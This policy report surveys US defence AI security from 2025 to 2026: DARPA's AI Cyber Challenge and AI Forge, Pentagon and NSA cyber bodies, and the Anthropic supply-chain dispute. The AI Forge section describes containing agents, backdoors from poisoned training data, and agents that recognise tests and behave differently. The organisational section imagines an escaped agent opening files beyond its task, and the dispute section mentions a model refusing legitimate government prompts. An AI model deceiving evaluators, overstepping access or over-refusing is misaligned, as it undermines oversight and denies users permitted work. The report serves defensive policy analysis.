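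The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally gave the total as 70 and later corrected it, so some of its other material understates the success rate. Using the corrected total, the systems found 86 per cent of the flaws and patched 68 per cent, compared with 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal. Part of the improvement may have come from a change in the rules. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

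The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The results slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show that all 11 patches were for Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in C programs and patched none of them, although they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in the contest will carry over to the C code common in operating systems and embedded devices.

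DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, counting any successful submission as a task, including a proof or a verdict on a bug report. Patching a flaw cost more. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. A single team would probably pay less per flaw, because the teams often worked on the same ones, but neither figure includes two years of engineers' salaries. Even so, the computing cost is low enough for a defence ministry to scan its important software regularly.

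Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits and provided technical support. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation contributed experts. The credits totalled $1.05 million, far less than the $22.5 million in prizes that DARPA listed for the semifinal and final. Access to the models probably mattered more than the money, since the teams could compare and combine several companies' models.

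Trail of Bits, a small New York security company, came second without using expensive reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues found that its system broke the work into small, well-defined steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. This is encouraging for a military that wants to run such a system on a closed network, where it may not have access to a developer's best model.

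All seven finalists have since released their systems as open-source software, and Trail of Bits also released a version that runs on a laptop, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). The agencies set aside another $1.4 million to reward teams for getting their technology into real critical infrastructure software, in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. Defenders therefore have working tools and the right to change them, but it is less clear how many use them. DARPA's account does not name any military network that uses them.

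The contest was right to focus on patching, because by mid-2026 software owners had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found. Automatic patches could therefore be more valuable to Gold Eagle than another way to search for flaws. Someone still has to review each patch, because a hurried repair can break a program or introduce a new flaw. When a few volunteers maintain a program, their time may still limit repairs, even if each patch costs almost nothing to produce.

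### AI Forge

On 1 June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, announced AI Forge with help from CAISI. AI Forge is meant to make AI itself more secure and reliable, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge used AI to protect ordinary software. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) explains that companies have little commercial reason to study many of the problems that matter most to national security. University teams would do the research, with access to the companies' models and computing power.

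The agencies chose the problems with their eventual users. A workshop in January brought together eight frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The AI Forge research agenda that DARPA published in June lists 15 challenges in three areas, and the organisers plan to revise it every six months:

- interpretability, which means understanding why a model behaves as it does;
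- control, which means keeping a system within its operators' intentions;
- adversarial robustness, which means keeping a system reliable while someone attacks it.

Several of the challenges concern containing AI agents. One is to build secure sandboxes that limit what an agent can do and prevent it from carrying secrets between networks with different classification levels. Checking every action beforehand could make the agent too slow to be useful, so the agenda suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest. For example, an agent might read maintenance records freely but need permission to send a file off the network.

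Poisoned training data is another challenge. DARPA believes it is probably impossible to guarantee that every document in an internet-sized collection is clean, and warns that a very small number of altered files can create a hidden weakness. It therefore wants training methods that limit the influence of bad data, and tests that reveal its effects even when nobody can find the altered files. Such tests would help the Pentagon apply its section 1513 framework, because a contractor could show that a model behaves properly without proving that all its training data was clean.

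The agenda also addresses the problem that some agents can recognise a test and behave differently, so a good score may not predict how they behave in service. DARPA wants tests that change the agent's surroundings unexpectedly and search for rare but catastrophic failures. Such tests would make the NSA's and CAISI's results more reliable. None of the 15 challenges specifically covers stopping spies from copying a developer's weights, so AI Forge would add to the Pentagon's security rules rather than replace them.

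DARPA planned to open a forum of companies, universities and government agencies in summer 2026 to choose, fund and manage the projects. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, handles the applications. Each university may submit one proposal per round. A governing council then picks some teams to present their ideas and selects the winners. Projects would receive between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), a letter from the programme's manager at DARPA. The first round had a lower ceiling of $1.5 million per project, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the forum's online platform.

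The teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so that a defence contractor or a small software company could use the work without negotiating with the university. Rivals could use it too, which is a reasonable risk for general methods of protecting AI but less reasonable for research that reveals how to defeat a particular defence.

In late August 2026 the forum's site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Its government sponsors included US Cyber Command, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. The participant list included no AI companies, although they had helped choose the research problems and the programme depends on their models. They may have been working with the agencies under separate agreements. In late October DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page still described the forum as one the agency would establish,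 so the forum may have been delayed or the page may have been out of date.

Projects last 12 months, so the first cannot finish before late August 2027 on the normal schedule. AI Forge has produced a shared list of problems and attracted a lot of interest from universities, but it has not yet produced anything defenders can use. Frontier models may change considerably during a year-long project. The six-monthly revisions should keep new projects relevant, but teams already at work will need access to newer models to check that their methods still work.

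## How the new bodies fit with older defence cyber organisations

The Pentagon had several channels for working with companies on cybersecurity before the AI bodies of 2025 and 2026 appeared. Most of these channels protect the networks of companies that hold military information. A frontier developer with a Pentagon contract can generally use the channels, but they offer much less protection for its unreleased models and have little to do with containing its agents.

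### The older organisations

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to serve the defence industrial base. It offers contractors free services, including a filter that stops their computers from reaching known malicious sites and scans of their internet-facing systems. Analysts at large cloud and security companies exchange information with NSA analysts about foreign hackers, and the companies can then strengthen products that thousands of smaller firms use.

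Many frontier developers qualify for the free services, which are open to any company with a Pentagon contract or subcontract. They would gain little from the filter, since most can afford a better one. The analysts' exchange could be much more valuable, because the NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a developer's staff before the developer does.

The AI Security Center, which the NSA announced in September 2023, is part of the Collaboration Center. It looks for weaknesses in AI systems and works on guidance with companies, universities and allied governments. Its first major guide, published in April 2024, was mainly for organisations that deploy AI systems built by others. Section 6601 of the 2025 defence law shifts the NSA's work towards the developers of AI systems. The center is the closest match among the older bodies to the partnership that the Senate proposed.

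The Enduring Security Framework brings the NSA, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence together with technology, communications and defence companies. Each working group addresses one shared risk and writes recommendations, as with 5G networks in 2021 and software supply chains in 2022. Companies contribute their engineers' time and gain influence over the advice. A frontier developer could join as a technology company without holding a defence contract.

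The Framework operated under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let officials and companies meet privately without following the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended that arrangement in March 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive later reported that CISA was developing a replacement. Until companies have equivalent legal protection, their lawyers may advise them to say less in joint meetings, which would weaken any new AI group modelled on the Framework.

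The Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs a voluntary programme for contractors, who report suspicious activity and receive threat reports and malware analysis in return. Membership used to require clearance for classified work, but a 2024 rule opened the programme to contractors whose own systems handle certain unclassified defence information. Separately, a standard contract clause requires contractors to report intrusions affecting that information, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovery.

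That clause would not normally apply if a spy copied a developer's model weights from a research network that held no defence information. The October 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would therefore extend an existing type of duty to model weights, with the same 72-hour limit.

US Cyber Command exchanges information with companies through a programme called Under Advisement. The command's Cyber National Mission Force, which confronts foreign hackers, runs it over unclassified channels. Companies describe the attacks they see, and the military shares technical details from its own operations. A company's ability to observe attacks matters more than whether it has a contract. Frontier developers could contribute something new, because their usage logs may reveal an attack before it reaches any network.

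CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, launched in 2021, is the civilian counterpart. It plans for major cyber threats and shares information with cloud, security and telecommunications companies, and the NSA and Cyber Command also take part. In 2024 it held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents. In January 2025 it published a playbook, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. So frontier developers already had a voluntary government forum on AI security, run by CISA rather than the Pentagon, nine months before the Senate voted for a new one.

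These terms date from 2025 or earlier, and staff cuts may since have changed what some of the bodies deliver. The damage is clearest at CISA: CyberScoop reported in *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* that the agency had lost about a third of its staff and that organisations that once relied on it were turning to industry alliances, consultants or other governments.

### Who owns AI security inside the Pentagon

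No single office is responsible for AI security. The Chief Information Officer sets the security rules for the department's networks and runs CMMC. The assistant secretary for cyber policy handles strategy and advises on cyber forces. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the office that puts AI into service. The NSA advises all of them and has a leading role in protecting national security systems.

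The Chief Information Officer has the most direct control over how staff use AI, as the September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software shows. President Trump has nominated the current officer, Kirsten Davies, to be National Cyber Director, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), so the post may soon be empty. The Senate had not confirmed her by late November.

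Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, is also the Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of Defense. Her deputy, Paul Lyons, said at a May event that her office was looking for new ways to use companies' abilities "across the cyber spectrum of operations", MeriTalk reported. Congress strengthened her position through Section 1502 of the 2025 defence law, which the Congressional Research Service noted moved the Senior Military Advisor for Cyber Policy under her authority. Her office is the natural place to decide how far companies may take part in military cyber operations, but it doesn't run the networks or buy the models.

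Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gained control of the AI office in August 2025. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in the memo making the change that it would help drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House task force, so he can take a company's concern from the Pentagon to the president's advisers. He has the widest reach of these officials in AI matters. However, an official whose job is to get AI into service quickly may not be the best judge of when to slow down for security.

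On 13 November 2026 the Department of War announced that it had renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to the official release as reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a September executive order that requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Existing programmes, open solicitations and partnerships with companies continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The renaming gave the office no new security powers, and the duties Congress assigned to the Pentagon's AI chief still apply.

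The renaming made it harder for companies to find the right person. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website lists only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that the officer appointed to that job had left and that several other senior posts were vacant. Companies with existing contracts presumably know whom to call, but an outside researcher who found a dangerous flaw in Maven would have more trouble finding the right contact.

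Former officials expected problems even before the renaming. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the department's AI work in January 2026, Breaking Defense asked former directors of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for their views. One liked the reasons for the change but predicted "friction ahead", and his successor, Mike Groen, agreed.

If an AI agent on a Pentagon network started opening files its task did not require, the Chief Information Officer would want to isolate the affected systems. The Super Intelligence Office would have to decide whether to suspend the model elsewhere, and the developer would hold some of the records needed to find the cause. Cyber Command and the NSA would also become involved if the behaviour looked like the work of a foreign intelligence service. The department could decide in advance who would lead the response, and tell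 developers, without waiting for Congress to reorganise it.

### Where the work overlaps and where nobody owns it

The table compares the older bodies with the newer ones by task. It includes some proposals, marked as such.

| Task | Older bodies | Newer bodies and proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging threat information with companies | NSA's Collaboration Center, DC3, Under Advisement, CISA's Collaborative | Cyber Command's industry roadmap (proposed) | Several channels for similar information |
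| Finding and fixing software flaws | CISA and DC3 disclosure programmes | Gold Eagle | Overlap, with no public process for matching DC3's reports to the others |
| Writing AI security guidance | NSA's AI Security Center, Enduring Security Framework, CISA's Collaborative | Section 1513 framework, federal working group on AI security | Overlap |
| Testing frontier models | NSA's AI Security Center, CAISI | Classified tests under the June order, Pentagon model assessment team | Risk of repeated tests |
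| Recording AI failures on military systems | DC3, for intrusions at contractors | House programme and Senate repository (both proposed) | No clear owner yet |
| Protecting weights that the Pentagon has not acquired | NSA's AI Security Center, by advice | None | No office can generally require it |
| Warning the military about an escaped agent | CISA's Collaborative, voluntarily | White House task force, still discussing standards | No clear owner |

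Federal guidance on AI security increasingly overlaps. In October the council of federal chief information security officers announced a working group on AI security governance, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. The group is meant to help those officers make decisions faster and give them a framework for governing AI systems. The Pentagon's section 1513 framework has to address some of the same topics for contractors, so a company that sells one model to both civilian and military agencies could receive two sets of advice about the same control. Sharing drafts would prevent most of this duplication.

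Some duplication is useful. If both DC3 and Cyber Command warn a company about the same hackers, the company loses a few minutes, whereas a missed warning could result in a stolen model. Duplicate tests and reports are a greater burden because they take up the time of the few engineers who understand a model well enough to explain its behaviour.

Incident reporting could become the worst case of overlap. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its fiscal 2027 defence bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law and include a central repository for incident reports. The House bill has its own reporting programme. A proposal from Banks and Gillibrand would add deadlines for large AI contractors, and DC3 already receives reports of network intrusions. If Congress enacted all three proposals unchanged, a developer whose agent leaked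 controlled files might have to describe the same event in four different ways. A single form that goes to every office with a right to see it would be far better, and negotiators could require one in the final text.

It is not clear which US agency would lead on protecting a developer's unreleased weights. The government assigns a lead agency to each sector it considers critical infrastructure, but AI has no sector of its own. The Pentagon leads for the defence industrial base and CISA for information technology, and a frontier developer with a military contract could fall under both. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes creating an AI sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres.

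Such a designation would give the industry access to more federal services and establish which agency a developer should call first. It would not by itself force a developer to protect its weights, because a lead agency mostly advises and coordinates. It would also give the main role to an agency that has recently lost many of its experts. The Pentagon would still need a way to pass on classified warnings, so the AI Security Center would have to stay closely involved.

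### A new forum or a larger old one

One argument for a separate AI forum is that the older Pentagon bodies grew up around contractors that build weapons or handle military documents. An AI developer may be important to national security well before it sells anything to the armed forces, and contract-based eligibility could exclude it until then. This argument is weaker now that so many developers work for the Pentagon. But Anthropic, whose Mythos model caused much of the year's alarm, was not part of the May 2026 agreements, and a body that bases membership on contracts can lose a member whenever a contract ends.

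The assets also differ. DC3 analysts know how to examine malicious software taken from an infected computer, but they may be less prepared for a report of distillation, or of a model that behaves differently under test. A specialist group could bring together people who understand training and model behaviour. It could also agree on what evidence to keep after a failure, which a forum built around network intrusions might overlook.

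Speed is a weaker reason to create a new body. It would have to hire staff, write rules for confidential information and obtain clearances before it could do much, and the threat would keep growing in the meantime. The NSA's center already has secure buildings, intelligence and working relationships with large technology companies, so adding an AI group there should take much less time.

New bodies can be slow to start, as CISA's experience with another planned one shows. In July 2025 the White House called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, the kind of organisation through which companies in one sector exchange warnings. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then the agency's head of cybersecurity, knew of no completion date and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to get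 the design right so that industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Four months later the president ordered the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, which does part of the job planned for the center.

Developers have limited security staff to send to meetings. A company could already be dealing with the AI Security Center, CISA's Collaborative, Gold Eagle, CAISI and the Pentagon's assessment team. A large company can assign someone to each, but a start-up may have to choose, and it will probably choose the one that affects its sales.

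On 8 October 2026, House Democrats Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson reintroduced a bill to create an AI security task force inside CISA, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The task force would draw staff from across the agency, coordinate CISA's AI work, advise organisations on the risks of using AI and brief Congress twice a year. CISA would have a year after enactment to set it up, so even extending an existing agency would not be quick. The bill would help CISA organise itself, but it would not replace an exchange between the Pentagon and developers.

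For that exchange, the best choice is probably a dedicated group within the NSA's AI Security Center, open to any developer of highly capable systems whether or not it has a contract. The group could cover theft and tampering from the start and add a channel for reporting escaped agents. A separate statutory partnership would be better if the NSA could not gain developers' trust.

General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. One commander can more easily connect the NSA's defensive advice with what Cyber Command learns from foreign networks. But the joint command may add to companies' worry that the NSA would use their reports for spying. Written limits on such use would help, as would letting companies send some reports through CISA, if it has enough staff to handle them.

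### The criticism that the task force leaves out CISA

President Trump announced the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, personnel chief Scott Kupor and Michael. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported that the task force would review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend improvements. Its first report is due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

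The next day, Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. On 2 November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), he reported experts' warnings that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Those operators were on the task force's agenda ten days later. CISA has spent years building relationships with them, so its knowledge would be useful even if it had no vote.

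CISA had already been marginal to the government's response to powerful models. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that Andersen had joined early White House calls with technology companies about Mythos but, according to one source, had little influence on the process. However, officials considered in June having CISA use Mythos to scan federal networks, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026), and the agency later helped to build the Gold Eagle software. The evidence therefore better supports critics' claim that CISA lacks a voice in strategy than a claim that it has no role in AI security.

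The complaint about expertise starts with the task force's leader, Clayton, who is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, not an AI researcher or technology executive, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice and now oversees the intelligence agencies that track foreign hackers. A coordinator needs people around him who understand the technical details, even if he doesn't understand all of them himself. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian news report, lists the NSA as a participant and says the group will work with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. If so, the task force has access to technical staff and an indirect link to CISA, which would be easy to make direct.

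Clayton also temporarily took over as National Cyber Director in November, after Trump removed Sean Cairncross. Lawfare had reported doubts about whether Cairncross had the expertise to lead on AI and cybersecurity, and explained that the office exists so that someone in the White House coordinates the response to risks that cut across agencies. With Clayton in both posts, the task force and that office should agree easily. But he also runs the intelligence agencies, so he may have little time for a company that needs a quick decision.

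The administration has not publicly given a specific reason for leaving CISA off the task force. It came closest to replying on 25 November, when the White House announced it would reorganise its cyber teams under the National Security Council and Homeland Security Council to integrate the government's programmes. Townhall reported that a spokeswoman called this a "whole-of-government approach". CISA had added more than 200 people to critical jobs and expected over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

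Those hires would replace only some of the staff CISA has lost. At a congressional hearing six days earlier, the agency was said to have nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Another 400 hires would leave it about 600 below its January 2025 level if that figure already accounted for the 200 recent hires, or about 400 below if it did not. Security clearances also slow recruitment, and IBTimes UK reported that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for them in September.

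CISA also lacked a permanent director. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for 19 November, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). A confirmed director would be an obvious addition to the task force. Because Palantir built the Maven Smart System, LoSapio would know the Pentagon's AI work unusually well, but he would also need clear rules for decisions that affect his former employer.

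The NSA has kept more of its staff, which partly explains why it has become so central to the new arrangements. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned that a purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could weaken the agency's ability to coordinate the testing in the June order. The Center also criticised the order for not explaining how either agency would get the staff and money for its new duties.

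### The proposed Under Secretary

The Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill would give one senior official much more control over the Pentagon's cybersecurity. It would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would also be the department's Chief Information Officer and the Secretary's Principal Cyber Advisor. The new official would have the same rank as Michael, and so could argue with him as an equal about how much security a new AI system needs.

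The main benefit would be faster rule-making in response to threats, because the same person would advise the Secretary on what hostile states are doing in cyberspace and set the security requirements for the department's networks. Companies would also have a more obvious senior contact for problems that affected both them and the department. The drawback is that the post would take the adviser's role from the assistant secretary for cyber policy, less than a year after Congress strengthened that office. An official with a huge network to keep running might also give less attention to strategy.

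The change would still leave AI security divided between two officials. The committee's summary does not mention moving the Super Intelligence Office, which deploys AI, so that office would apparently remain with Michael. The split could be healthy if the new under secretary had the power to delay an unsafe deployment. Without that power, the two officials would have to take their disputes to the deputy secretary, and companies might still get different answers from each.

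The committee also wants an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the right organisation and resources, and a separate study of the cyber advisers in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Congress could wait for those findings before deciding how the new post should relate to Cyber Command and the advisers. But Davies's departure would leave the Chief Information Officer's job open in the meantime, and good candidates may hesitate to take a post that Congress could soon redesign.

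The under secretary's post was still only a proposal in mid-November 2026, and the full Senate had not passed the bill containing it. Negotiators could create the post, begin with the House subcommittee's proposed review of cyber responsibilities, or drop the idea. Unless the final bill creates the post and the president signs it, cyber responsibilities will remain divided among the Chief Information Officer, the assistant secretary and the research under secretary.

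## Why companies take part, and what divides them from the Pentagon

Companies join defence forums to learn about attackers, win contracts and influence the rules. In return, they expose some of their secrets and lose some control over how the military uses their products. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over that control and led to rulings by two federal courts.

### What a company gains and what it risks

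A Pentagon contract can be worth more to a large developer for the business it attracts than for its direct income. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But defence contractors also build Anthropic's Claude models into products they sell to the government, and military approval may reassure civilian customers.

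That approval takes a long time to get. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A start-up might run out of money before it is cleared, while a company that already has clearance can receive classified warnings.

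Taking part can expose a company's trade secrets. A developer that submits an unreleased model for testing shows officials what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and those officials also deal with its rivals. Reporting an incident can also create evidence for a lawsuit, and existing legal protections only partly prevent this.

Military work can also cause trouble with a company's staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that accepts military terms its researchers dislike may lose some of them to competitors.

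### How the Anthropic dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the California court, the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

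Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic* that the emails show a dispute over guardrails rather than access.

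When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be calling the company a danger while insisting that the department could not do without it.

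Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government had previously reserved the label for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*. Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement laws on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

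Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March, and the results conflict.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the law | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
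| Position on 20 November 2026 | Struck down by the August ruling | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### Each side's case

Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, which the California court quoted at length. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to the company's conduct, writing that it had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", had become hostile in the press, and had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation.

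In a later declaration, Michael explained what he meant by an approval role. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If this account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

Anthropic replied that it had no technical means to do what Michael feared. Once it has delivered a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Its two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical way to enforce. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

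Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's technical evidence. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also held that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these wider penalties.

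The D.C. Circuit, which reviewed the designation under the other law, found "ample support" for the Pentagon, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

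Much of the legal disagreement is over whether the 2018 law applies only to suppliers that intend harm. The majority read "manipulate" in the law to include arranging or controlling something, so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to passages of the ruling quoted in Anthropic's request for rehearing. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported the company's argument that this reading presumptively covers every government contractor. Its concern is reasonable, because every developer decides how to train its next model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition.

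The Pentagon has a strong case for not buying a model whose terms it cannot accept. Its case for the label is weaker, because the label also restricts what other companies may use. Michael gave a broader justification on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That doesn't match the California court's account that the company had insisted on only two restrictions. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before he spoke, so investors may now react to such statements.

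The request for rehearing, filed on 13 October, asks all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to reconsider the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported it (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by then, so the dispute looked likely to continue through December.

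### Cooperation with a sanctioned company

The government wanted Anthropic's help with cybersecurity even while it was trying to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company in April. On 17 April, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the California court, the White House budget office was preparing protocols to let agencies use Mythos despite Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, and NASA and the Pentagon's NSA had begun deploying it.

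In May, a government spokesperson said that Anthropic's civilian testing partnership with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, was also "ongoing" under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Michael told CNBC that month that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch cyber vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker. His distinction has some merit, because an agency can check a flaw that Mythos finds before acting on it, whereas a commander may have no time to check a model's advice in battle. But it does not explain why the NSA could safely let a company that might sabotage Claude bring Mythos onto its networks. Lin thought the talks were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

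The designation could also make military suppliers less secure. Hürriyet reported that contractors must certify that they do not use Claude in their Pentagon work. A company that wanted to check a weapon's software with Mythos might therefore have to use another tool, even if Mythos was the best available.

The effect on candour may be worse, though it is harder to see. Amodei explained the two restrictions by describing how Claude behaves and where it fails, which is the kind of information a security forum needs. In court, the government also brought up a fault from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had worked with officials to fix it. Other developers could conclude that admitting a weakness is dangerous when the recipient can later use it to justify a sanction.

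Anthropic did not withdraw from security work, and other companies have not publicly done so because of the case. But a company can attend meetings and still withhold its most awkward findings. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by promising not to use security reports in contract disputes, except where a company has concealed a danger. The House's proposed incident programme would offer some of this protection.

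According to the commentary *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House also refused to let Anthropic give important European firms access to Mythos, although the company wanted to. Officials may have feared that the model would leak. But such a refusal leaves foreign companies, some of which may supply allied forces, with weaker tools for finding security flaws in their own systems.

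### The agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon replaced Claude without waiting for the courts. OpenAI announced a deal to put ChatGPT in classified military settings around the time of the designation, according to Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"*. In an internal memo later obtained by the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor and had just lost the work, so his opinion is not independent evidence about those safeguards.

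The May 2026 agreements, which left Anthropic out, cover planning operations and targeting weapons more precisely, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems.

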